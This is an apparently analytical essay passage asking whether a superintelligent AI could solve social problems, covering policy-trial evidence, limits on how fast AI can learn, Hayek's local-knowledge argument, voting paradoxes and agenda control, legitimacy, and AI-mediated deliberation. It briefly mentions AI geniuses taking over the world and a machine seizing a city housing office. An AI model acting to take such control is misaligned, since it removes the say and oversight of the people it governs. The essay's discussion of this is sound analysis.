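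These successes mostly had a countable target and relied mainly on a tool or payment. They required a few minutes of people's cooperation, or helped people do something they already wanted to do. Hardly any depended on changing anyone's values.

New tools can help even with problems that seem to be about habits. Falk gave diet as an example of a habit that intelligence can do little to change, and decades of advice failed to stop obesity from rising. But in a 2021 trial, people who took the drug semaglutide lost about 15% of their weight in 16 months because it reduced their appetite. Many who stopped taking it regained most of the weight within a year, but people can keep taking it to keep the weight off.

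Laws can also work without a new tool. Cook and Ludwig report that when American states raised the school leaving age, pupils stayed in school longer, and each extra year raised their later earnings by 10 to 14%. Legislatures could require reluctant teenagers to attend without persuading them to like school.

### Why strong levers are hard to find

A strong lever is an action that a government could take to reliably produce a large, lasting improvement. There may be few strong levers left, people may have failed to find them, or politics may prevent anyone from using them. The evidence so far doesn't show which of these is true in general, but it favours different answers for different problems.

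Pyle (2023), in *Knowledge Generation and Uncertainty in an Unpredictable Social World*, an invited reply to Stevenson, argues that the trials can't distinguish a world without strong levers from one where they are rare. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that a proportion p of all possible programmes are strong levers, that researchers picked 122 programmes at random, and that a trial would always recognise a strong lever. The chance of finding none is

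(1 − p)¹²²

If one programme in 20 were a strong lever, this chance would be about 0.2%, so we can rule out a rate that high. If one in 100 were, the chance would be 29%, and for one in 1,000 it would be 89%. But researchers do not choose programmes at random. Their failures are stronger evidence that there is little to find if they are good at picking the most promising programmes, and weaker evidence if they are bad at it, as Rossi thought the politicians who designed programmes were.

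If no known kind of intervention can produce large effects, a superintelligent city government's programmes would improve outcomes by the same few percentage points as a human government's, unless it invented a new kind. Large effects seem least likely from short courses and counselling that try to change adults, because researchers have tested so many of them.

If interventions with large effects exist but are rare, intelligence would be much more useful. A superintelligence could compare thousands of possible programmes and pick the few worth testing, although it would still have to wait for the results. A few such interventions may exist for crime. Murder rates have risen and fallen too much to be considered fixed, and almost no randomised trials have tested promising measures such as removing lead paint. But large changes in crime may have causes that no government controls, so they do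 not prove that an effective intervention exists.

The obstacle to raising low incomes is often political. In 2021 the US government sent most families with children monthly payments, on top of other pandemic aid. By the Census Bureau's broader measure, child poverty fell to 5.2%, the lowest on record. Congress let the larger payments lapse, and the rate was 12.4% in 2022. The government still knew how to reduce child poverty, but politicians disagreed about the cost and about whether parents should have to work to receive the money. A superintelligent adviser could have designed a cheaper scheme or one that more members of Congress would accept, but Congress would still have had to pass it.

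Pyle adds that political obstacles also affect what researchers know. A trial in a prison or a police force needs the cooperation of the people who run it, who may refuse to test anything that threatens their position. Some effective interventions may therefore remain unknown because somebody blocked the trials that would have identified them.

If politics is the main obstacle, a superintelligence that can only give advice will achieve little more than today's experts. One that controls the budget and the police would not need anyone's permission to act on what those experts already know.

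### Force and very large budgets

We can learn little about such a ruler from randomised trials. Ethics committees don't let researchers make people much worse off, and budgets limit how much researchers can improve people's lives. A trial also needs a comparison group unaffected by the programme, so it can't test a change that affects a whole society. Stevenson excludes reforms on that scale from her claim. Pyle extends Stevenson's image of the orange in a bowl, writing that a small push may always fail, but nobody knows how high the sides are, and a hard enough push might send the orange over the edge.

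In March 2022, El Salvador's government suspended basic legal rights and began mass arrests of suspected gang members, eventually locking up well over 1% of the population. The murder rate fell from about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 to about 2 in 2024. *It's Hard to Change People* attributes a fall of 70% or more to the imprisonment but cites no study for the figure, and murders had already dropped steeply from a peak in 2015. Even so, no counselling programme has produced a change close to that size. The crackdown also did enormous harm, since the police arrested many innocent people and hundreds of prisoners died in custody.

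Rossi described this kind of limit in 1987. He wrote that age is one of the strongest predictors of crime, but that a society with democratic and liberal values can do little about how many young people it has. He also thought that democratic institutions probably could not change personalities on a large scale. Some of the failures in the evaluation record therefore reflect the limits of the measures that free societies allow. An AI that did not share democratic and liberal values would have more options than any programme in Farrington and Welsh's survey.

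More options do not always lead to better results. Cook and Ludwig list large schemes that ended badly, including the collectivisation of Soviet farms and the forced movement of Cambodians from cities to the countryside. Expensive projects can also fail. The Gates Foundation and several American school systems spent about 575 million dollars on a project to make teachers more effective, but RAND evaluators found in 2018 that it had not improved students' results overall.

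Force seems to work best when a ruler wants to stop people from doing something and can check whether they have stopped, and less well when the goal depends on their willing effort. China's government could punish couples for having a second child, although births had already fallen sharply before it introduced the one-child policy. Since ending that policy, the government has offered couples money and longer leave to have more children, but births have kept falling.

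## How much faster could a superintelligence learn what works?

A government with an unlimited budget and complete control of its police would still have to find out which programmes work. We learn this mostly by trying them, which takes time. A superintelligence could learn far faster than we do if thinking can replace most of these trials, but only somewhat faster if it can't.

### Amodei's limiting factors

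In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. An air force gains very little from one more pilot if it has run out of planes, and Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way.

He lists five factors that may hold back even a very intelligent agent:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another.
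- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and slow institutions.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

A city that tests a job-training course faces all but the last of these. It has to wait for the course to end, then wait again to see whether people keep their jobs.

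Amodei expects AI to find ways round many of these limits over time, for example by inventing cheaper experiments. He is most optimistic about biology, where he thinks a few discoveries, such as gene editing, drive most of the progress. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could also have been made much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks a larger supply of talented researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. Social policy has had far fewer breakthroughs of this kind, so it is hard to tell whether more talent would speed up progress there as much.

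Amodei's view changed little in 2026. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated that the response time of the physical world may limit powerful AI, but still gave a "country" of 50 million AI geniuses a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. In a February interview, he described AI adoption as fast but not infinitely fast, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. In September, he still thought AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

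In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) puts more weight on the human constraints. She expects regulation and slow clinical trials to hold back medicine more than ever, no matter how much AI speeds up the earlier research. Her other example is housing, which has become more expensive even though we have known for decades how to build better homes.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), similarly says that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might, for example, be unable to restore the climate and biodiversity to pre-industrial levels. None of these writers measures how much the limits would slow a superintelligence down.

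### A model in which every test takes the same time

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a simple formula for the effect of the world's fixed speed. Suppose a city has a long list of ideas for preventing evictions, and a share r of them are productive, meaning that they work. Testing an idea takes the same time whoever does it. With probability β, the planner recognises a productive idea and tests it. Otherwise the planner picks one at random, which is productive with probability r. The chance that a given test is of a productive idea is therefore

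β + (1 − β)r

A perfect selector has a β of 1, so every idea it tests works. If one idea in ten on the list works, an ordinary planner with a β of 0.1 picks a working one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The perfect selector is therefore 1/0.19, or about 5.3, times as fast. If each trial takes two years, the ordinary planner needs about ten and a half years on average to find something that works, and the perfect selector needs two.

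The advantage depends on how rare the good ideas are:

| Share of ideas that work (r) | Speedup of β = 1 over β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 5.3 |
| 1% | 9.2 |
| Close to zero | Almost 10 |

When half the ideas work, even a poor selector soon finds one. As good ideas become rarer, the speedup rises toward a limit equal to the ratio of the two planners' β values, which is 10 here.

Luuk also simulated agents that explored 100 linked hypotheses. The agents could test some hypotheses only after confirming others, and most simulations included useless hypotheses as decoys. A digital test took one unit of time and a physical test took 100. The table compares an ordinary agent (β = 0.1) with a superintelligent one (β = 0.9).

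| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, most facts known, no decoys | 22 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Digital, most facts known, 3 decoys per real hypothesis | 98 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Digital, few facts known, 9 decoys per real hypothesis | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Physical, few facts known, 9 decoys per real hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |

The superintelligent agent was up to 82 times as fast as an agent that chose almost entirely at random. But in the physical setting it took more than ten times as long as the ordinary agent did in the comparable digital one. This gap comes mostly from how long Luuk assumed the tests take. The simulation shows what follows if physical tests are slow and nobody can speed them up, but it can't show whether that is true.

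The ceiling of 10 is also less informative than it looks, because nobody has measured β for human planners. If β were 0.01, the ceiling would be 100. We can avoid guessing β by using the ordinary planner's success rate. A perfect selector never picks a failure, so its speedup is one divided by that rate. It would have made the search about four times as fast in the criminal justice trials, where 24% succeeded, and would make it more than 50 times as fast for drugs in preclinical research, of which under 2% succeed.

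These figures measure how often programmes succeed, not how much good they do. A superintelligence might choose programmes with much larger benefits, or think of new ones. Luuk's agents all work from a fixed list and end up at about the same level, so intelligence only affects how soon they reach it.

### Better tests, and more of them

Luuk calls the fixed length of tests the model's strongest assumption. He defends it by arguing that researchers must also test any faster method before relying on it. But they have to do that only once, and he accepts that later tests could then be much quicker.

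A study of job training in California shows how this might work. In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and two colleagues combined several early measures of employment into one index. They found that data from the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years. The method assumes that the early measures capture every way the training affects later employment. They could check that it worked in this case only because they had the full nine years of records.

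Luuk's tests also give a yes-or-no answer about one idea at a time. He argues that richer tests would add little because a perfect selector already runs nearly the fewest tests possible, but that minimum assumes one answer per test. A housing office could randomly vary ten features of a scheme in one trial, such as the wording of a letter and the timing of a visit. If the features don't affect one another much, the office would learn about all ten in the time Luuk's perfect selector needs to test one.

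Running trials side by side also helps, and takes less intelligence. If one idea in ten works, a planner who picks 22 at random and tests them all at once has a 90% chance of finding at least one that does, since 0.9²² is about 0.1. In a 2021 study, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes to encourage exercise on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Nearly half of the programmes increased visits while they ran, and outside judges could not predict which would do best. Running that many trials reduces the need to guess well, but it requires money and many willing participants.

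Intelligence does less to reduce the number of participants a trial needs. Detecting a one-percentage-point fall in the re-arrest rate takes tens of thousands of people because so many other things affect whether someone is arrested. Analysts can remove some of this noise by predicting each person's outcome beforehand. If their predictions explain a fifth of the variation, as the best models did for children's grades, the trial needs about a fifth fewer people.

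Parallel trials also can't help when each one depends on the result of the last, so five successive two-year trials take ten years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examined a similar limit for AI systems that build better successors. He found that their abilities can't grow towards infinity in a finite time unless the length of each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. With rounds of fixed length, progress can still be faster than exponential if each round brings a large enough gain. A superintelligence limited to five trials in ten years might therefore still learn far more from them than we would.

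Researchers can answer some questions without a new trial. During the Vietnam War, the American government drafted young men by a lottery based on their birthdays. In 1990 the economist Joshua Angrist used the lottery and social security records to estimate that white veterans were still earning about 15% less in the early 1980s because they had served. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked a circulation disorder to thick blood, and others reported that fish oil made blood thinner. Nobody seemed to have connected them, and a small trial later found that fish oil helped some patients. A superintelligence that could read every archive would presumably find many more connections like these, though archives mostly cover policies that somebody has already tried.

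### Predicting an experiment without running it

A planner could try new policies on simulated people. In *can AI solve “wicked problems”?*, Levine asks whether a large enough language model could represent enough of a society to overcome the difficulty of studying something as complicated and unique as a school system. He treats the moral choices that would remain as a separate question.

The first large test of this idea was encouraging. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 American survey experiments with about 105,000 participants. In a typical experiment, only some participants read a message, and then everyone answered the same questions. The researchers asked GPT-4, then a leading model, to answer as many different imaginary Americans would. They compared the effects on its answers with the effects on the real participants' answers.

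The correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean the predicted effects rose and fell exactly in line with the real ones. It was 0.90 for unpublished experiments the model could not have seen in training. The model did at least as well as human forecasters. However, GPT-4's predicted effects were much too large on average, which a correlation doesn't measure. The model was also less accurate on a separate set of very large studies that compared many similar treatments, especially when these measured what people did instead of what they said.

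Studies from 2025 give a mixed picture:

- Yaoyu Chen and colleagues asked language models to predict the conclusions of about 300 field experiments in economics. The predictions were right 78% of the time, but less often when the experiments involved gender, ethnicity or social norms. Many of the results were already in print, so the models may have read about some of them.
- Akaash Kolluri and colleagues trained a small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. Its predictions for experiments it had not seen were 26% closer to the real pattern of answers than they had been before the training.
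- Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of real people from their answers to hundreds of questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's.

These studies used models that are now well behind the best, and newer ones may do better. The deeper problem is that most survey experiments record an opinion minutes after someone reads a message, whereas a housing office wants to know where families will be living in five years. Researchers have far fewer results of that kind to train or test a model on.

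Even imperfect predictions could save a lot of time. Suppose a city has 100 ideas and ten of them work. A model picks out eight of the good ones and, by mistake, 18 of the 90 useless ones. The city then has 26 ideas to test, and nearly a third of them work, so it can expect to find a good one after about three trials instead of ten. If the policy is cheap and easy to reverse, such as a new reminder letter, the city might reasonably skip the trial. It would be much riskier to demolish a district because a simulation predicted good results.

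Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a reason to doubt that simulation could ever be complete. In open environments, interacting variables produce more possible outcomes than any physical computer could work through. For example, 300 yes-or-no policy choices can be combined in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a planner can find a good combination without checking them all, just as chess programs beat humans even though no computer can search every possible game.

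### Hayek and local knowledge

A simulation can also fail because nobody has recorded the facts it needs. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this the centre of his case against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He thought economists paid too much attention to scientific knowledge and too little to "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about temporary opportunities. Statistics can't convey this knowledge to a central planner, because compiling them lumps together things that differ in location and quality.

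Hayek argued that prices solve much of this problem. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without anyone having to tell them why.

The economist Arnold Kling applied this to AI in 2024, in Reason's *Not Even Artificial Intelligence Can Make Central Planning Work*, which counts organising an economy as a wicked problem. He argued that chatbots find patterns in text without absorbing the knowledge in it, which is less convincing now that AI systems prove new theorems. His better argument is that some knowledge isn't in any data. People may not know how they would trade one good against another until they face a choice at real prices, and nobody knows how customers will use a new invention until they have it.

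Kling's example is the Vision Pro, Apple's newly introduced headset. It sold poorly, as some sceptics had expected because it cost $3,499, so people could partly predict the result. Kling thinks AI could improve economic policy by simulating thousands of varied characters, but he expects only an incremental gain.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the best case against Hayek, arguing that AI can turn a growing share of local knowledge into data that a company can copy and send anywhere. For example, Walmart's head office can now learn from its sales records which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream, something a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive.

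AI also lets a head office process more information. In their model, a company has N similar shops and its head office can keep track of K of them. Central control is certain to be more efficient than leaving the decisions to local managers if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when the head office coordinates a shop with the others, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could achieve alone. Suppose there are 100 shops and α is 0.2. If the head office can keep track of 20 shops, λ has to be at least about 6 to meet the condition. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, λ has to be at least about 1.2.

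The model depends on the disputed assumption that local knowledge can be transferred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in reading faces, handling rare cases and understanding unusual preferences, but they expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that optimists about AI planning tend to ignore the difference between kinds of knowledge. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that planners could never collect enough data for accurate predictions.

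The Walmart example also partly supports Hayek. The company's records show what shoppers chose at the prices in its shops, so they come from the market that a central planner would abolish. A computer that assigned flats to tenants would have no such records. A tenant may not know whether an extra room is worth a longer commute until she has visited two flats and compared the rents.

But an AI could make her that offer. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the person on the spot, and an AI that can run millions of copies of itself could put a copy in every housing office and let rents adjust. So his argument is much stronger against a planner that abolishes prices than against one that uses them. Even an AI that used prices would have to wait for tenants to choose, and it would learn what they really prefer only if they had genuine alternatives.

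## Can greater intelligence settle disagreements about values?

Even if a city council could use a superintelligence to learn exactly how a rent subsidy would affect every household, the councillors might still disagree about whether to introduce it, because tenants would gain and taxpayers would lose. Some people say a superintelligence couldn't settle this because no answer is correct. Others say that no procedure can combine people's views fairly, or that a machine has no right to decide. People often treat these as one claim, but any of them could be true without the others, and they have different implications for what a superintelligence could do.

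### Is there a correct answer?

*Will AI Solve Our Wicked Problems?* (Levine, 2026) considers three views of how people decide questions of value. One is that people simply want some things and hate others, and that getting what they want matters because they have feelings. On this view, a machine that felt nothing would have no preferences worth counting, so people should decide together. But Levine points out that if the aim is to satisfy as many preferences as possible, a computer could do the calculation. If it knew everyone's preferences, it would probably calculate better than a council. It would still need a rule for weighing one person's preferences against another's, and for dealing with people who want very bad things.

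Another view is that questions of value have right answers. Utilitarians, for example, think the best policy is the one that produces the most welfare. If they are right, a machine that knew all the facts could identify that policy, perhaps with less bias than a human. Levine objects that philosophers still disagree about which moral rule is correct. He also doubts that good moral reasoning follows rules at all, because we judge a school or a market as a whole, not as a set of separate variables. This doubt is less convincing against current AI than against a calculator, since language models also learn from examples without applying explicit rules.

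On the last view, all moral opinions are purely subjective, including the opinion that we should satisfy people's preferences. A machine that knew every fact would still have no reason to favour any policy, and the city might as well let the machine decide as roll a die. Levine rejects this view on the grounds that it clearly matters what we do. Even someone who accepted the view would have no reason to keep the decision away from a machine.

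Facts alone would settle some disputes. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. So even this dispute is partly about facts, such as whether disabled people would feel pressure to die.

But someone still has to choose the goal. *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges* (Socher, 2026) describes an AI system that Socher helped build to design taxes for a simulated economy. The researchers told it to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. Suppose one tax plan scores 0.8 for equality and 100 for productivity, and another scores 0.6 and 130. The products are 80 and 78, so the first plan wins. If we care more about productivity and multiply by it twice, the results are 8,000 and 10,140, and the second plan wins. Even perfect predictions of both plans'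 effects are not enough to decide which formula to use.

Moral realists, who think moral questions have correct answers regardless of what anyone believes, would reply that a better reasoner might find the right formula. Forethought quotes Bostrom's suggestion that the human brain is badly suited to philosophy, and that our most celebrated philosophers are like "dogs walking on their hind legs". If so, centuries of human disagreement are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could discover. Forethought thinks AI will very probably become better at ethical reasoning than any human.

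This is a serious reply, but we would have trouble recognising the right answer. Ethics has no equivalent of the computer checks that verify mathematical proofs, so we might be unable to tell a correct moral argument from a merely persuasive one.

Even a correct answer might not end the disagreement. Forethought argues that the true morality, if there is one, would probably strike most people as alien, and they might refuse to act on it. They might also choose AI advisers the way politicians choose human ones, to help them act on views they already hold. If there is no true morality, we have little reason to expect people who reflect separately to reach the same conclusions. Their views could move further apart the longer they reflect, so better advisers, by helping them reflect further, might make them disagree more. Nobody has yet observed people with such advisers, so this is speculation.

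People who disagree about values can also gain from a bargain. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. A superintelligence could presumably find many more such bargains than we do, if people told it honestly what they wanted.

Anthropic leaves the nature of ethics open in a document describing the values it wants its model Claude to have. If there is a true ethics that binds all rational agents, Anthropic hopes Claude will follow it. If there isn't, but humanity's moral traditions would grow towards a consensus, it wants Claude to follow that consensus. If there is neither, Claude should follow the ideals that Anthropic itself chose for the document, as people committed to them would refine them.

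### Can any procedure combine people's rankings?

We could give up on finding the correct policy and ask only for one that fairly reflects what people want. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, found a problem with this too. Suppose three councillors are choosing between a rent subsidy, new flats and job training:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
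| Ana | Subsidy | Flats | Training |
| Ben | Flats | Training | Subsidy |
| Carla | Training | Subsidy | Flats |

Ana and Carla prefer the subsidy to flats, and Ana and Ben prefer flats to training, yet Ben and Carla prefer training to the subsidy. Whichever policy the council adopts, two of the three councillors would prefer the same alternative. So even a superintelligence that knew their rankings perfectly could not identify a policy that the majority wants most.

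The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other procedure would avoid the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle like the councillors'.
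- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

In 1951 Arrow proved that no procedure can satisfy all five conditions when there are more than two options. The theorem covers every possible procedure, including ones nobody has thought of, so even a superintelligence couldn't find one that satisfies them all.

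However, the theorem does not make fair group decisions hopeless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most researchers in the field now study the trade-offs of giving up one condition or another.

Some groups never have the troublesome rankings. Suppose the councillors disagree only about the size of the subsidy. Each has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such voters always produces a consistent ranking, with the median voter's favourite first. If the three favourites are 50, 100 and 300 dollars, the council chooses 100. Discussion sometimes moves people's preferences closer to this pattern, so an AI that improved discussion might help.

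A group can also drop the condition that its choice between two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. The Borda count does this by giving options points for their place in each person's ranking. Suppose five neighbours are deciding how to use an empty lot. Three rank a garden first, a playground second and a car park third. The other two rank the playground first, the car park second and the garden third. With two points for first place and one for second, the playground wins with seven points, while the garden gets six and the car park two. But if the neighbours remove the car park, which none of them ranks first, the garden beats the playground by three votes to two.

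AI companies already use something close to this rule. To train a language model, they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the replies to give every possible answer a score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that under ideal conditions these scores rank the answers in the same order as a Borda count, which favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. If engineers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict, the ranking follows a different voting rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. Even if engineers treat this choice as statistical, they are also choosing how to resolve disagreements about values.

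Another way round the theorem is to collect more information than rankings contain. If people grade each option from "excellent" to "terrible", the group can rank the options by their median grades and satisfy versions of all five conditions. This works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "excellent". We could also try to measure how strongly each person feels, but Amartya Sen showed that this helps only if we can compare the measurements between people. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense. A superintelligence might measure feelings in the brain far better than we can, but people could still dispute whether one person's relief should count as much as another's.

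### Who controls the order of votes?

When preferences run in a cycle, the order of voting can decide the outcome. If the council first chooses between the subsidy and flats, the subsidy wins and then loses to training. If it starts with flats and training, flats win and then lose to the subsidy. If it starts with training and the subsidy, training wins and then loses to flats. The chair can therefore get any of the three policies by saving it for the last vote.

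The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that this power can be almost unlimited. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied votes on policies that vary in two or more ways. Suppose the council has to set both a housing budget and a training budget. In millions of dollars, Ana wants 20 for housing and 20 for training, Ben wants 32 and 20, and Carla wants 20 and 32. If we plot the two budgets on a graph, each councillor prefers whichever proposal is closer to their own ideal point. The chair makes four proposals:

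| Proposal | Housing | Training | Who prefers it to the previous budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | 24 | 24 | |
| 1 | 27 | 27 | Ben and Carla |
| 2 | 27 | 14 | Ana and Ben |
| 3 | 37 | 24 | Ben and Carla |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | Ana and Carla |

The housing budget ends at 4 million, although no councillor wanted less than 20 million. All three would rather have the budget they started with, even though a majority voted for each change.

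The chair picks two councillors, draws a line through their ideal points, and proposes a budget directly across that line from the current one, but slightly closer to the line. Both councillors will prefer the new budget. McKelvey proved that repeated votes like these can lead from almost any policy to almost any other, unless some policy can beat or tie with every alternative. With two or more dimensions, such a policy exists only if the ideal points are unusually symmetrical. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences.

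This makes it hard for a planner to get agreement on a solution to poverty, because almost any budget would lose a vote to some alternative. The same disagreement helps someone who wants power over the council. If all three councillors had the same ideal budget and had already adopted it, the chair could not move them from it. Disagreement about values can therefore block a solution while giving power to whoever decides what people vote on and in what order.

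### What limits the chair's power?

In *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) list the assumptions behind this all-powerful chair. She must know every voter's preferences. Voters must support whichever option they prefer at each step, without looking ahead or making pacts, and they must notice and vote for even tiny improvements. There must also be no rules limiting the number of proposals or dictating their order.

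Real assemblies often break these assumptions. Parliaments in the English-speaking world usually end by voting between the surviving proposal and the status quo. Under that rule, the 4-million housing budget would lose to the starting budget three votes to none. Feld and colleagues also show that leading voters away from the centre of opinion can take an impractically long series of votes.

A superintelligent chair could overcome some of these limits. It could estimate people's preferences from what they say and do, and plan a much longer series of votes. *A Theory of Optimal Agenda Design* (1981) showed that this planning is a well-defined calculation, at least when the list of options is fixed and voters don't look ahead. But intelligence alone would not remove the limits imposed by rules that require the status quo to be voted on last or let other members make proposals.

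Looking ahead protects voters less than we might expect. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) studied a chair who chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. We can adapt their example to the first council. The rent subsidy is already in force, and the chair is also considering a padded subsidy, which pays tenants the same but costs more because her friends run it. Each councillor ranks the padded subsidy just below the plain one. The chair likes the padded subsidy best, then flats, then training, and the plain subsidy least.

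At each vote, she proposes her favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the one in force. The table shows where the council ends up if everyone looks ahead:

| Policy in force | One vote left | Two votes left | Three votes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subsidy | Training | Flats | Padded subsidy |
| Training | Flats | Padded subsidy | Padded subsidy |
| Flats | Padded subsidy | Padded subsidy | Padded subsidy |

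With three votes left, the chair proposes training. The councillors know that accepting it will lead to the padded subsidy and refusing it will lead to flats. Ana and Carla prefer the padded subsidy to flats, so they vote for training, even though it is Ana's least favourite policy. All three councillors would have been better off with the plain subsidy, which they could keep by making a binding pact to reject everything. Without such a pact, Ben and Carla would vote for training if the chair proposed it in the last round.

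Ali and colleagues prove that the chair always gets her favourite policy if there are enough rounds and if, for every other policy, she and a majority both prefer some alternative. The second condition almost always holds in the standard model when policies vary in three or more ways, and she can create it by adding payments to voters. Her power also depends on a deadline and on nobody else being able to make proposals. If the council can reopen the question indefinitely, she has much less control.

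Some practical evidence suggests that agendas affect what groups decide. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how two members of a large flying club designed the agenda for a meeting about which aircraft to buy, and the club chose the fleet those two wanted. The researchers concluded that controlling the agenda could by itself determine a group's decision in some circumstances, but they did not know the limits of that range.

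However, cycles may be uncommon. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (Deemen, 2014) reviewed the evidence and found opinions ranging from very relevant to practically irrelevant. *BallotRank* (2026) examined 538 American elections in which voters ranked the candidates. In all but two, one candidate would have beaten each of the others one-on-one. The same was true of only about 74% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service, though some of the rest may have had ties rather than cycles. These elections may be a poor guide to budgets, because a few legislators can divide money in countless ways.

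### Does a machine have the right to decide?

A superintelligence might find a good compromise and a reasonable way to count votes but still have no right to impose either. Levine treats this lack of legitimacy as a separate source of wickedness. When he asked ChatGPT whether AI could resolve wicked problems, it replied that AI can optimise for values but "cannot choose them in a legitimate way". That reply mainly reflects how its developers trained it. Levine thinks models refuse to settle such questions only because their developers have so far chosen to make them refuse.

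The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that philosophers use "legitimacy" in two senses. A government is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really does have that right. Philosophers disagree about whether this right depends only on how a government makes decisions or also on how good the decisions are. If quality counts, a superintelligence could earn some legitimacy by governing well, but if only the procedure counts, people would still have to authorise it, however intelligent it was.

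In 2017 researchers at MIT designed an algorithm that chose new starting times for Boston's public schools. Its plan would have let more teenagers sleep later and saved money on buses, but it would have changed the times at most schools. Parents protested, and the district dropped the plan within weeks. Some parents objected to the new times, and others to having had so little say in the decision. A more intelligent algorithm might have found times that upset fewer families, but predicting parents' views would not have given them a say.

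Normative legitimacy limits what counts as a solution, but not what an agent can do. Suppose a machine took over the city's housing office and set exactly the rents that the council would have chosen. Anyone who thinks tenants and voters must have a say would deny that it had solved the problem, but the tenants would still have to pay those rents.

People's beliefs about legitimacy have practical effects. According to *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, a regime without wide support is likely to suffer deadlock, instability and possibly violence. These risks would limit a machine that needed people's cooperation. But people can wrongly believe that a ruler is legitimate, and they can obey without thinking about whether it is.

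Levine fears something like this will happen with AI. He compares AI to social institutions such as markets and bodies of law, which take in a vast number of human decisions and produce answers that no single person fully understands. A labour market sets wages that nobody voted for, and most people accept them. He thinks people may accept an AI's answers to wicked problems in the same way, because those answers arrive instantly and cheaply and our own are not clearly better. He also thinks making these decisions is valuable in itself, so people would lose something by handing them over even if the AI's answers were good.

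## How well does AI persuade people or help them agree?

A city's dispute over rent subsidies would be less wicked if tenants, landlords and taxpayers came to want the same policy. An AI could help by mediating, looking for a position that everyone can accept, or by persuading people to adopt a position chosen in advance. In experiments, AI has done both better than the people it competed against. But the mediator changed few minds, and most of the persuader's effect faded within months.

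### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five.

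Suppose a group is discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately writes a short paragraph explaining their opinion. One language model then drafts many statements that might express the group's shared views. A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts, and the system uses these predictions to simulate an election. The members then rank the top drafts themselves, criticize the winner, and receive new drafts that address their criticisms. The process takes about 15 minutes. The limits of voting procedures still apply, but the group is not limited to a fixed list of options, because the first model can always write more.

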